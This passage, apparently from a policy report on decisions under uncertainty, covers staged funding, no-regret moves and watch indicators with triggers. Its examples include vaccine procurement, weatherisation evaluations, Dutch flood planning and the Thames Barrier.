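| None | – | – | October 2021 | September 2022 |
| Actual | $390 billion | $1.6 trillion | July 2021 | June 2022 |
| Recommended | $557 billion | $2.7 trillion | March 2021 | October 2021 |

Some larger figures include more than the benefit of getting vaccines early. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) values the capacity for 3 billion courses a year at $17.4 trillion, but this is the value of the vaccines and not only of their early arrival. *The Value of Medical Innovation in the Fight Against COVID-19* (Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues, 2025) credits vaccines and treatments with years of life worth $372 billion and $933 billion in extra economic activity in the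 United States over one year. It compares output with the second half of 2020, so the estimate of economic activity also includes any recovery that would have happened anyway.

*Impact of the 100 Days Mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024) does measure the benefit of speed, but at a pace nobody has yet achieved. In its simulation, having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying the virus would have prevented 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, a benefit valued at about $14 trillion. Such sums depend heavily on how economists value a life. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* cautions that the standard values are based on how people value small changes in their risk of death, and that the vaccines mostly saved older people, who had fewer years left to live.

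These estimates come from one team, Ahuja, Athey, Castillo and their colleagues, who had urged governments to spend more. Even if their figure for the United States were five times too high, the benefit would be $78 billion, compared with the $18 billion that Operation Warp Speed spent on its six vaccine candidates.

The team also worked out how many candidates to fund. It assumed a 10 percent chance that no Covid-19 vaccine would work, a 20 percent chance that a given technology would fail, a further 20 percent chance that a particular version of that technology would fail, and a 50 percent chance that a single vaccine in final trials would fail for reasons specific to it. A vaccine in final trials therefore had a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28.8 percent chance of success. Adding a second would raise the chance of at least one success to 43 percent if it was of the same type, or 48 percent if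 it used a different technology. Funding the best 20 candidates would raise the chance to 87 percent, compared with 98 percent if their failures had been independent.

Ahuja and colleagues used their model to recommend that the United States fund 27 candidates and spend more than three times as much as it did. Several vaccines then succeeded, including two based on messenger RNA, a technology that no licensed vaccine had used. The researchers concede that this may have been luck, or that they may have underestimated the odds of success or the correlation between candidates. Six candidates turned out to be enough, but a buyer in the summer of 2020 could not have counted on that.

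### Bets that are too small and pilots that mislead

A fund that spreads its money thinly can end up with many pilots from which it learns nothing. Suppose a training course raises the share of students who find work from 50 to 60 percent, and a fund compares 40 students who take it with 40 who do not. The usual statistical test would detect the improvement only about 15 percent of the time, and would pass a useless course 2.5 percent of the time. With the payoffs from the first example, this pilot loses 4.6 on average. A more lenient threshold could raise that average to barely above zero. To detect the improvement 80 percent of the time, the fund would need about 385 students in each group. It would do better to run one trial of that size than nine small ones.

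A pilot can also give accurate results but test the wrong thing. Vaccine trials showed whether a vaccine protected people, but not whether factories could make hundreds of millions of doses. By the end of January 2021, the companies with authorised vaccines had released 64 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March. GAO reported shortages of factories, trained staff and materials, and waits of four to twelve weeks for items that used to ship within a week. By the agreed date, AstraZeneca had delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it had promised the European Union.

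Social programmes face a similar problem. A pilot may use the two best teachers in the country, while a national programme must hire thousands of ordinary ones. In the first example, if every good project passes the pilot but more than half of the bad ones pass too, the staged plan loses money. A fund can reduce this risk by running the pilot with ordinary staff and budgets, or by testing the step most likely to fail at full size, even if another step would be easier to test.

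### When to stop

The gain from a staged bet comes from stopping projects that fail the early stages, which organisations find hard. Suppose the pilot in the first example is perfect, but the managers go ahead with half of the projects that fail it. The expected gain falls from 41 to 0.5. If they go ahead with all of them, the expected loss is 40, the same as without a pilot.

Kerr and colleagues give several reasons why large companies keep bad projects going. Managers fear for their careers, the parent company can always find a little more money, and people can interpret an ambiguous result as the one they hoped for. Organisations that cannot stop projects also tend to start safer ones, and so miss out on their boldest ideas.

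A good stopping rule does not depend on the money already spent. Let V be the payoff if the project succeeds and R the cost of finishing it. The investor should continue only if the chance of success, revised after the latest result, is above R/V. In the first example, R/V is 90/600, or 15 percent. A project that passes the fairly good pilot has a 0.08/0.26, or 31 percent, chance of success and should continue. One that fails the pilot has a 0.02/0.74, or 3 percent, chance and should stop.

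The rule sometimes favours finishing a project that should never have started. If the investor has spent 60 of the 100 and the chance of success is still 10 percent, the last 40 buys an expected 60. Managers can exploit this, because a project that always seems to need only 40 more will pass every review. The investor therefore also needs a cap on total spending, fixed at the start, after which the project must compete for money with new proposals. The cap will occasionally stop a project worth finishing, but that is acceptable when the people estimating the remaining cost are the ones who want the money.

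The investor should write down the pass mark, the decision date and the cap before the pilot begins, when nobody has a result to defend. Funding should end on that date unless the project passes, so that continuing, rather than stopping, requires a decision. Someone outside the project should judge the result. Venture firms often bring a new investor into each round for this purpose, and universities ask outsiders to review candidates for tenure. The fund should reward a clear answer, even a negative one, because managers who expect punishment for a failed pilot will design one that cannot fail.

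## No-regret and low-regret moves

A no-regret move is an action that is worth its cost in every future considered, and an action that comes close is usually called "low-regret". Planners often look for no-regret moves first, because an investor who makes a staged bet still loses the cost of the first stage if the project fails. A board can approve a no-regret move even if its members disagree about how likely each future is, but it is often hard to establish that an action qualifies.

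### Two lists of moves

*Strategy Under Uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) sorts company decisions by how they pay off across scenarios. No-regrets moves have a positive payoff in any scenario. Big bets bring large gains in some scenarios and large losses in others. Options are modest investments that the company can later expand or abandon.

Typical no-regrets moves are cutting costs, studying competitors and training staff, though Courtney and colleagues think adding capacity or entering a market can also qualify. They warn that managers who distrust their own judgement often retreat into cost-cutting and quality programmes, which are useful but do not replace a strategy. They give FedEx as an example of a big bet. When Frederick Smith entered the delivery business, consultants could give only a broad range for demand for overnight service. Smith bought and refitted a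 fleet of small jets anyway, and came close to bankruptcy in the first two years before the company changed its industry. Chemical companies facing an unproven process often choose an option instead, buying the right to license the process within a set period.

Hallegatte (2009), in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change*, drew up a list for infrastructure that has to last through a changing climate. It has five kinds of measure:

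- No-regret measures bring benefits even if the climate does not change. A water company that repairs leaking pipes gains under almost any rainfall.
- Reversible measures keep the cost of a wrong forecast low. A city that refuses building permits on land that may flood can grant them later if the land proves safe, but it cannot easily clear a district once people live there.
- Safety margins add spare capacity while it is cheap. Water managers in Copenhagen have designed drains for 70 percent more runoff than the city has now.
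- Institutional measures change rules and services instead of structures. A coastal town can rely on early warnings, evacuation plans and insurance, and adjust them every year, where it might have built a sea wall.
- Shorter-lived investments bring the next decision closer. Where a river may begin to flood, builders can put up cheaper houses that will need replacing sooner.

Most of these measures cost something even if the danger never comes. A city that refuses building permits gives up profitable development if the land was safe, and a cheap house wears out even if the river stays low.

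A margin is also cheap only at the design stage. In 2011 a cloudburst dropped more than 120 millimetres of rain on Copenhagen in two hours and caused about €1 billion of damage, according to Euronews (2024). The City of Copenhagen's *Climate Change Adaptation and Investment Statement* (2015) estimates that expanding the existing sewers would cost 20 billion kroner or more, carrying the water along the surface would cost 11 billion, and taking no action might cost 16 billion. On these figures, the surface scheme was worth building, but enlarging the sewers would have been worse than doing nothing.

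### Three claims under one name

People who call a move no-regret may be making any of three claims about it:

- The do-nothing test: the action does at least as well as doing nothing in every future.
- The best-use test: the action does at least as well as every other use of the same money in every future, so its regret is always zero.
- The small-regret test: the action's largest regret is below some limit that the board has set.

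Courtney and colleagues define no-regrets moves by the do-nothing test, although the name fits the best-use test better. Some writers use a weaker test than either. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes no-regret moves as ones that should prove worthwhile under "most scenarios", a definition that would include many big bets.

If doing nothing scores zero, all three of the fund's strategies pass the do-nothing test because none has a negative payoff. The test therefore cannot help a board choose among them if it can afford only one. It would also exclude the demonstration project considered earlier, which loses 20 points if the technology arrives late but has the highest expected value under the first forecaster's probabilities.

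Doing nothing may also be worth more than zero, because the treasury could spend the returned budget elsewhere. If it would fund a hospital worth 40 points in every future, only the general skills option still passes, because its payoff never falls below 45. If the hospital is worth 50, no option passes.

No strategy passes the best-use test, because none is best in all three futures. If one were, the board would choose it regardless of beliefs about arrival dates. General skills has the smallest maximum regret, but that regret is 55 points, more than half the highest payoff any strategy offers, so it is hard to call the strategy low-regret.

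Small additions to a plan pass the best-use test more easily. Suppose that for 2 percent of its budget the fund could keep a register of specialists to call on at short notice, worth 3 points in every future. If payoffs are proportional to spending, the same money would earn at most 2 points in the early future, 1.2 in the middle one and 2 in the late one. The board should therefore set up the register whichever strategy it chooses for the other 98 percent.

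*Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change* (Hallegatte 2010) lists better building norms among the no-regret strategies. The lecture also compares two plans for Paris, one based on stricter norms and early retrofitting and the other on air conditioning for vulnerable people. One climate model projects that Paris will have weather like that of Bordeaux by 2070, and another projects weather like that of Córdoba in southern Spain. The first plan would limit the harm in a Córdoba climate, but in a Bordeaux climate it would waste part of the investment, because the second would have been enough. Stricter norms also raise building costs and rents, so a family looking for a cheap flat might lose in both climates.

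### Home insulation that should have paid for itself

Hallegatte also asked why people leave no-regret options unused. In Mumbai, adaptation could cut the direct losses from a once-in-a-century flood below their current level. Hallegatte suggested that capital markets work badly, that poor residents have little political weight, and that responsibility is split among too many institutions.

Economists had long asked why most homeowners in rich countries did not insulate their homes. Engineers had calculated that insulation would pay for itself in lower bills, even without counting any climate benefit. Economists called this the efficiency gap and explained it by poor information, lack of credit or short-sightedness.

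The largest American programme to close the gap is the Weatherization Assistance Program, which has insulated and repaired more than 7 million low-income homes since 1976 at no charge to the occupants. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Program Evaluations* page in August 2009 reported that households saved $1.83 in energy for every dollar the department invested. According to *Weatherization Works* (Tonn, Carroll and colleagues, 2014), that year's stimulus law raised the programme's budget from about $225 million a year to $5 billion over three years. Before work begins, an auditor enters the home's details into a computer model, and the programme pays only for measures predicted to save at least a dollar for each dollar spent.

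Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested the projections on 34,161 Michigan households that seemed eligible. They could not deny anyone a federal benefit, so they randomised encouragement to apply. A canvassing firm visited and telephoned about a quarter of the households, chosen at random, and helped them with the paperwork. The other households could still apply on their own.

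The campaign raised participation only from about 1 percent to 6 percent, at a cost of more than $1,000 for each extra home, but this was enough to measure the savings. If 5 extra homes in every 100 receive the work and average energy use across the encouraged group falls by 1 percent, those 5 homes must have cut their use by about 20 percent, provided the encouragement changed nothing in the others. The researchers looked for changes in energy use among encouraged households that did not take part and found none.

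The study found a saving of about 20 percent, far less than the model had projected. The table assumes that the work lasts 16 years and costs $4,585, the average for homes that took part because of the campaign.

| Per home | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved each year, million British thermal units | 56 | 17 |
| Value of all savings, discounted at 3 percent | $9,810 | $2,920 |
| Yearly return, counting the household's gains | 11.9% | −2.3% |
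| Yearly return, counting society's gains | 3.1% | −7.8% |

At a 6 percent discount rate, the measured savings are worth $2,349, about half the cost of the work. The return to society is lower than the household's return, even counting the benefit of lower emissions, because part of the household's savings is a transfer from other customers. When one home uses less gas, the others must pay more of the fixed cost of the pipes. The work cost about $201 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided, while the US government valued avoiding a ton at about $38.

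The 20 percent figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 36 percent. At the top of that range and a 3 percent discount rate, the savings would cover the cost but would still be little more than half of the projection. Fowlie and colleagues also compared weatherised homes with those of applicants who had not received the work. From this comparison, which was not randomised, they estimated a saving of 8 to 10 percent, with a much narrower margin of error.

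### The case for the programme

A common explanation for disappointing savings from insulation is that people turn up the heating afterwards, which economists call rebound. If so, they gain warmth instead of money. Fowlie and colleagues measured the temperature in several hundred homes and found the weatherised ones about 0.7°F warmer, a difference that could be chance. They valued the extra warmth at less than $2 a year.

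NASCSP, which represents state weatherisation programmes, criticised an earlier version of the study. It objected that only two local agencies took part in the experiment, and that families usually apply because of a crisis, such as a broken furnace, rather than because a canvasser persuaded them. Repairing a broken furnace raises energy use, which could partly explain why ordinary applicants saved less than the households the canvassers recruited. The repair still helps the family, so energy savings alone understate what the programme does for such homes.

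Defenders of the Weatherization Assistance Program put most weight on health and safety. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, credits the programme with more than $13,000 of benefits per household in *Federal Weatherization Assistance Program Provides Benefits Four Times Its Costs*. The figure comes from evaluations that the Department of Energy commissioned from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Fowlie and colleagues reply that Oak Ridge's estimate of nearly $5,000 for deaths avoided depends on a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. The evaluators used a series of assumptions to turn the answers into death rates, and left out the harm from higher radon and formaldehyde levels in the treated homes.

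At a 6 percent discount rate, health, comfort and safety would have to be worth about $2,240 per home to cover the gap between the cost and the energy savings. That is plausible for a family without a working furnace, and less so for one whose home was already warm. At that value, the work does as much good as giving the family $4,585 in cash. For a programme meant to help poor households, cash is a fairer comparison than doing nothing.

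The Illinois version of the programme did better than Michigan's but still fell short of projections. Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, studied more than 9,800 Illinois homes and found that the average home achieved 51 percent of its projected savings. Errors in the engineering model, especially about wall insulation, explained up to 41 percent of the shortfall. Bringing all contractors up to the standard of the best 5 percent would have removed up to 43 percent of it, and rebound explained at most 6 percent. In about 42 percent of homes, the energy benefits still exceeded the cost. A programme that could identify those homes in advance would have a much stronger case for being no-regret.

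### Why the claim looked safe

The Michigan homes achieved 30 percent of their projected savings, too little to cover the cost of the work. The projections had seemed to leave plenty of room for error, because the work cost $4,585 and would have broken even at 47 percent of the projected $9,810.

The engineering model overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25 percent. Testing the programme against a range of winters and fuel prices would not have revealed this error, because every run would have used the same equations, as in the Colorado River study.

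Low demand was also a warning that the benefits might be smaller than projected. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that economists spent decades explaining the efficiency gap without checking carefully enough whether it existed. Low take-up alone does not prove that the benefits are small, since applicants had to provide utility bills, proof of earnings and the deeds to the house. But the hours families spend collecting these documents reduce the net benefit, and the projections left them out.

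### Checking a no-regret claim

A board that hears a proposal described as no-regret can check the claim in six steps.

1. Decide which test the action should pass. If money is limited, doing better than nothing is not enough, so compare it with the best other use of the same money in each future.
2. Include costs that fall outside the budget, such as paperwork, disruption and higher rents, and note who pays them.
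3. Find the assumptions that every future shares, and calculate how wrong each could be before the action stops paying. Compare that margin with measured results from similar projects. If there are none, run a trial before spending the full amount.
4. Ask why people have not already done it. The answer may be an obstacle that the board can remove, or a cost that the proposal omits.
5. Look for futures missing from the list, and ask someone who opposes the action to describe one in which it fails. Courtney and colleagues advise companies to cover the probable range of outcomes and not necessarily the whole possible range. That keeps a planning exercise manageable, but a claim about every future has to survive the improbable ones too.
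6. If the action fails somewhere, report how much it would lose there and how likely that future would have to be for the action to stop being worthwhile.

The fund's list omits the future in which the technology never arrives. In that future, the register of specialists would be worth nothing, and the treasury could have gained 0.8 points by spending the same 2 percent of the budget on the hospital. The register is therefore low-regret rather than no-regret. In the original three futures it gains at least 1 point more than any other use of the money, so it remains worthwhile on average unless the chance that the technology never arrives is above about 55 percent.

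## Watch indicators and plans that change with them

A fund that has made its no-regret moves still has most of its budget left, and it may want to hold that money until it knows more. If so, it has to decide in advance what to look for and how to respond. A watch indicator, or signpost, is an observable quantity that planners track because it shows which future is arriving. A trigger is the indicator value at which a planned action or review begins. Where to set the trigger depends largely on lead time, the time between deciding on an action and the action taking effect.

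### Plans drawn as pathways

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, proposed a way to build a whole plan around this idea. Planners first find the conditions under which each action would stop being enough, called its tipping point. For example, a dike might protect a town until the sea has risen by one metre. That limit is the same in every climate scenario, and only the date when the sea reaches it changes. If the sea rises 10 millimetres a year, the dike is enough for a century, and at 15 millimetres a year it is enough for about 67 years.

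The Dutch government wanted this order of work because new national climate scenarios came out in 2006 and officials had to revise the plans based on the old ones. When planners start from tipping points, a new scenario changes the dates but not the list of actions.

One demonstration of the method uses the Waas, an invented river that carries goods to a port. Low water closes it to ships for 29 days in an average year, and the planners want no more than about seven. The demonstration simulates 30 futures, with ten weather sequences for each of three climate scenarios, to find when each action would fail.

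| Action | When it stops being enough |
|---|---|
| Present policy | At once |
| Medium-sized ships | Within about a year |
| Small-scale dredging | Late in the century, if the climate changes a lot |
| Small-scale dredging with medium-sized ships | Not this century |
| Large-scale dredging | Not this century |
| Small ships | Not this century |

The planners then map the sequences that remain open. The map looks like a one-way metro map, with a station at each tipping point where the plan can switch to another line. The planners drop the sequences that are impossible or too expensive and compare the rest on cost, side effects and the later choices they leave open.

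On the Waas, small ships or large-scale dredging would solve the low-water problem for a century. But small ships would cost a lot at the start, and large-scale dredging would not be needed for decades. The developers therefore prefer to begin with small-scale dredging, which can be followed by any of the three lasting solutions. They add cheap steps that keep those solutions available, such as finding places to put more dredged soil. They base the indicators and triggers on how often the river runs low.

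Switching from one action to another can be expensive. A shipping company that had bought medium-sized vessels would have to sell them if the plan switched to small ones. The developers later found that counting such transfer costs makes some sequences of actions much less attractive, and that the result is sensitive to the discount rate and to the unknown date of the tipping point. The method also needs actions that planners can carry out faster than conditions change.

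### How to set a trigger

Let T be the largest change a system can tolerate, r the yearly rate of change and L the lead time of the next action. The action has to begin when the change reaches

trigger = T − r × L

Suppose a town can tolerate 400 mm of sea-level rise and needs 15 years to build a new barrier. If the sea rises 10 mm a year, it will rise 150 mm during construction, so the town must start building by the time the rise reaches 250 mm. At 15 mm a year, the sea will rise 225 mm during construction, so the town must start by 175 mm.

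If the town sets the trigger at 250 mm and the sea rises 15 mm a year, the sea reaches the limit five years before the barrier is ready. If the town sets the trigger at 175 mm and the sea rises 10 mm a year, the barrier is ready seven and a half years early. At a 3 percent discount rate, paying that much sooner raises the barrier's present cost by about a quarter. If a flood would cost many times more than the barrier, the town should favour the earlier trigger.

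The formula uses the rate during construction, which may differ from today's. If the rate is 10 mm a year now and grows by half a millimetre each year, the sea will rise about 206 mm in 15 years and the trigger drops to 194 mm.

At the faster rate, the sea would pass the trigger before the town could reliably measure the rate, because the level in any one year depends on weather and ocean cycles as well as the trend. If yearly levels scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of σ, a trend measured over n years has a standard error of about σ × √12 ÷ n^1.5. With a scatter of 30 mm, the town needs about 12 years of records before rates of 10 and 15 mm a year are two standard errors apart. By then, the faster rate would have raised the sea 180 mm, past the trigger of 175 mm. Telling the rates apart would take longer in practice, because high years tend to come in runs.

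A shorter lead time eases this problem more than a better forecast would. Suppose design, land purchase and permits take nine of the 15 years, and the town completes them in advance.

| Rate of sea-level rise | Trigger with a 15-year lead time | Trigger with a 6-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm a year | 250 mm | 340 mm |
| 15 mm a year | 175 mm | 310 mm |

The two triggers are now 30 mm apart instead of 75, so a wrong guess about the rate does less harm. Even at the faster rate, the town will have about 20 years of records before it must commit to construction, enough to tell the rates apart. The designs may go to waste if the sea rises slowly, but they cost far less than a barrier.

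### Warnings from smaller floods

People in a coastal town care more about floods than about average sea level, but large floods make poor indicators because they are rare and come at random. A flood with a 1 percent chance in any year might not come for a century, or might come twice in five years.

In 2018 researchers in New Zealand proposed counting smaller events. They defined the point of unacceptable harm as a decade in which the sea reaches, five times, a height that now has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. Two earlier warnings use lower heights. The town begins planning at the first, called the early signal, and changes course at the second, called the trigger. The dates below are medians for six New Zealand sites under three scenarios of sea-level rise.

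| Stage | Chance today of reaching this height in any year | Start of the decade in which the sea reaches it five times |
|---|---|---|
| Early signal | 18% | 2030 |
| Trigger | 5% | 2043 |
| Unacceptable harm | 1% | 2054 |

The researchers had high confidence, which they define as 80 percent, that the signal would come before the harm, but only medium confidence, or 50 percent, that the trigger would. A more cautious trigger might easily have come decades too soon. The ranges of possible dates for the three stages overlap, so the researchers think it may be difficult to design signals and triggers from physical measurements alone.

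Chance alone is unlikely to cause a false warning. If the sea stopped rising, about 2 percent of decades would have five years with a tide at the signal height, and fewer than one in 10,000 would have five years with a tide at the trigger height. A premature warning is more likely to come when the sea is rising but still far below the level of concern.

The median dates leave 11 years between trigger and harm, but the imaginary town needs 15 years for its barrier. The town would also have to wait for the fifth high tide, which could come near the end of the decade. A community with a long lead time therefore has to start work at the signal and use the trigger only to confirm that decision.

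The same heights do not suit every coast. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, tides cause most of the variation in water level, so the rarest levels are only slightly higher than common ones. A small rise in sea level turns rare floods into frequent ones, and the early signals are already occurring. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, storm surges can be very large, and the New Zealand definition of harm might not be met before 2200. A single surge can devastate these places, so the researchers suggest a stricter limit for them. They also recommend watching for social changes, such as insurers refusing cover or banks refusing mortgages.

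### Causes, effects and slow detection

The Dutch Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for floods and water shortages, has a Signal Group of ten experts who look for reasons to change its plans. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the programme chose what the group should track. The programme wanted measurable indicators that would give a correct warning in time and that the responsible officials would believe and could act on.

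These aims conflict. Global average sea level is close to the cause of Dutch flooding and has a fairly smooth trend, so it may give an early warning, but it is of little use to a local water manager. The number of winter days on which a Dutch lake cannot drain into the sea is more relevant to the manager's job and more convincing, but it is noisier and changes later. The programme tracks both kinds of indicator.

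The researchers used simulated weather records to estimate when a trend would become detectable, assuming 4°C of warming by 2100 and the usual 5 percent significance level. The date by which half of the records showed a trend was between about 2025 and 2035 for the yearly rainfall shortage, and between 2035 and 2045 for average summer river flow. Sea level would probably show a trend sooner, by 2035.

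Dikes must withstand extreme river floods, but these floods change too slowly and erratically for the change to be detected in time. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest monitoring summer flow instead, because in this scenario summer flows fall while winter peaks rise. This works only while the two changes occur together. Researchers who tested indicators for the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre Dutch dam, found that the measured rate of sea-level rise has a similar weakness. It would reliably reveal a faster rise but would miss a strengthening of storms that weakened the dam's protection just as much.

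Trends can be detected sooner if less certainty is required. The Dutch researchers propose treating a trend as a strong signal below the 5 percent significance level, a moderate one between 5 and 15 percent, and a weak one up to 25 percent. A weak signal would be enough to start research or preparation. A large investment would normally wait for a strong one, unless construction takes 20 or 30 years and delay would be dangerous. This seems right, because the 5 percent standard limits false alarms but doesn't account for the consequences of a missed warning.

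### The Thames Estuary plan

The Environment Agency manages flood risk in England. Its *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2012) sets out how it intends to protect London and the estuary to the end of the century and beyond. After screening many possibilities, the agency kept ten options for the whole estuary. It planned for 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 but made sure that later planners could adapt the scheme to 2.7 metres, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), its summary of the first review.

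The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the number of times the barrier closes. Every five years it checks whether the estuary has changed as projected, and every ten years it revises the whole plan. The first full revision, in 2023, moved two of the main deadlines.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
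| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what will follow the present barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have it in place | 2070 | 2070 |

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* says that every option for replacing the Thames Barrier stays open until the agency chooses one. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that one indicator, sea level, was rising at about the expected rate, which gave no reason to change the 2070 date, but that another had departed from the plan because the barrier was closing more often than expected.

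The Environment Agency brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward by 15 years, to 2050, because of these closures. It closes the gates when it forecasts a tide that would overtop those walls, so closures become more frequent as the sea rises. Higher walls would let more tides pass safely. The agency chose the date after simulating future closures, including the effect of multi-year tidal cycles.

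The number of closures is nevertheless an unclear indicator of sea level rise, because the agency also closes the gates when the Thames is in flood, to keep the tide out and leave room for the river water. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a repost of a press feature, gives 4 closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 74 in the 2010s, a pattern that could be mistaken for a rising sea followed by a pause. In the wet winter of 2013–14, Carbon Brief counted 43 closures by 18 February, 38 of them for river flooding, and the total for the year reached 50.

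Fifty is also the most closures a year that the agency's guidance allows, because the barrier could fail if it regularly closed that often. The Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* (2023) explains that the agency must limit closures to preserve the barrier's lifespan. If the agency stops closing the gates for river floods, the number of closures will fall while the sea keeps rising. The total would then be a misleading measure of sea level, so the agency needs to record closures by cause.

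The barrier's lifespan may depend as much on its operating rules as on the climate. Ivan Haigh, a sea-level researcher quoted in the same feature, expects the barrier to reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if river closures continue. If the agency ends those closures, forecasts tides more accurately and at some point raises London's walls, Haigh is fairly confident that the barrier can last until 2050 or 2060.

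In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had given ministers a similar range. Greenwich Wire (2026), summarising the report, says the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The IET, a British engineering institution, puts the expected cost at £20 billion or more.

An earlier replacement date would leave the rest of the plan short of time. The agency intends to choose a new defence by 2040 and have it working by 2070, a lead time of up to 30 years. If London needs it between 2050 and 2060, the same lead time would require the agency to choose at some point between 2020 and 2030. In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke calls for a decision before 2040 and notes that the present barrier came 31 years after the North Sea flood of 1953. Most of those years went on deciding what to do, as construction began only in 1974.

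The reviews have worked in that the agency noticed a departure from the plan and moved its deadlines. Waiting also had some value, since a barrier for 90 centimetres would differ from one for 2.7 metres. The agency has brought the largest decision forward by ten years, but the barrier may need replacing ten to twenty years sooner than planned. Preparing designs for several options now would therefore protect London better than revising the dates again.

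### What an indicator is worth

The board can use the fund's payoff table to calculate what an indicator is worth. Suppose it can wait for a sign that the technology is coming early, such as a working prototype abroad. The sign appears with 80 percent probability if the technology is coming early and 20 percent probability otherwise. Under the first forecaster's probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, the chance of seeing the sign is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38 percent.

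If the sign appears, the chance of early arrival rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63 percent, and the crash programme becomes the best choice. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 10 percent and the institute is best. Weighting each payoff by the chance of reaching it gives:

- Sign appears, crash programme: 0.24 × 100 + 0.08 × 30 + 0.06 × 10 = 27
- No sign, institute: 0.06 × 0 + 0.32 × 60 + 0.24 × 100 = 43.2

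The total is 70.2, compared with 54 for building the institute today. The sign is therefore worth 16.2 points if waiting does not reduce the payoff. A sign that was never wrong would raise the payoff to 84 and be worth 30 points.

More generally, let h be the chance that the sign appears before early arrival and f the chance that it appears otherwise (the false-alarm rate). A fund that follows the sign can expect 54 + 30h − 39f points.

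| Quality of the sign | h | f | Expected payoff if the fund follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 84 |
| Good | 80% | 20% | 70.2 |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 56.4 |
| Useless | 50% | 50% | 49.5 |

Following the useless sign is worse than ignoring it. In this example, false alarms do more damage than missed warnings, because each extra ten percentage points of false alarms loses 3.9 points, compared with 3 for missed warnings. In a city threatened by floods, missed warnings would probably do more damage.

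The good sign also makes the board's disagreement matter much less. If the probability of the middle future stays at 40 percent, a fund that follows the sign expects 70.4 points when early arrival is 20 percent likely and 70.0 when it is 40 percent likely. The members can therefore agree on the plan even if their forecasts differ. But they have to agree on how reliable the sign is, and for a technology that arrives only once, there is no record of past signs to check.

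Waiting usually involves some loss. If it reduces every payoff by the same proportion, the fund should wait only if the loss is less than 1 − 54 ÷ 70.2, or about 23 percent. That allows at most five years of waiting if each year takes away 5 percent of what remains, and at most two years if each takes away 10 percent.

A second indicator may add little. If the fund finds another sign of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, its best rule is to start the crash programme only when both appear. This raises the expected payoff from 70.2 to 71.6. With three such signs, acting when at least two appear raises it to 76.8. But if all three depend on the same foreign laboratory's announcements, they amount to one sign and the payoff stays at 70.2. Haasnoot and colleagues likewise say that analysts must correct for correlation among the Dutch indicators to avoid overconfidence.

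### Indicators that people can influence

These calculations assume that nobody tries to trigger the indicator deliberately, but once a budget depends on it, people who want the money have a reason to do so. A company that hopes to supply the crash programme could stage a demonstration and call it a working prototype, and AI developers can train their systems to score well on a test that governments watch.

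Suppose promoters fake the sign in a quarter of the cases where it would not have appeared. The chance of seeing it then rises from 80 to 85 percent before early arrival, and from 20 to 40 percent otherwise. The expected payoff from following the sign falls to 63.9. If they fake it in more than about 64 percent of such cases, the fund does better to ignore the sign and build the institute today.

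The fund can make its indicators harder to game by choosing measures that are hard to fake, such as sales to customers who pay with their own money, and by having someone with no stake in the result do the measuring. Keeping the indicator secret would stop people from gaming it, but a public body that hides its reasons for spending will struggle to justify that spending. Several indicators with different owners are harder to manipulate together, and this is a better reason to use three than the extra accuracy.

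An institution can also distort an indicator without intending to, as the Thames closures show. Officials might redefine a "closure" or a "flood" for good administrative reasons and make the record behind the trigger inconsistent. The plan should therefore specify the definition along with the trigger, and anyone who changes the definition should recalculate the old figures under the new one.

### When the trigger comes and nobody acts

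An indicator is worth nothing to a board that would make the same decision whatever the indicator showed. If the fund sometimes ignores the sign and builds the institute anyway, its expected payoff before waiting costs is 54 plus 16.2 times the share of signs it acts on. If waiting costs 15 percent of the payoff, the fund has to act on at least 59 percent of the signs for waiting to be better than building the institute at the start.

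In its early work, the Signal Group warned that the sea might rise faster than the Dutch programme's scenarios assumed. The programme commissioned research into the consequences but did not speed up or change its plans. This may have been sensible, because the evidence was uncertain and weak signals are supposed to prompt research. It becomes a failure if each new warning leads only to more research. Some of the people involved also doubted that they needed the warning system, since the programme already used scenarios and reviewed its plans every six years.

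Governments find it easier to act after a disaster than when an indicator crosses a threshold, because a disaster creates victims and public pressure. The 1953 flood started the process that led to the Thames Barrier. Planners got the attention they needed only after that catastrophe, whereas a trigger is meant to attract it in advance.

Automatic triggers would remove the temptation to delay, but governments are unlikely to let a tide gauge reading trigger £20 billion of spending, and given the risk of false alarms they probably shouldn't. Automatic action suits cheap, reversible steps, such as commissioning designs or reserving land. For large, irreversible steps, the trigger can instead require a decision by a fixed date. The plan should name who must decide, require published reasons for declining to act, and set aside money for the first year of work. The fund's board could adopt a rule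 that if the sign appears, design work on the crash programme begins within a month, and members then have six months to vote on the rest.

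## Buying AI computing capacity before demand is known

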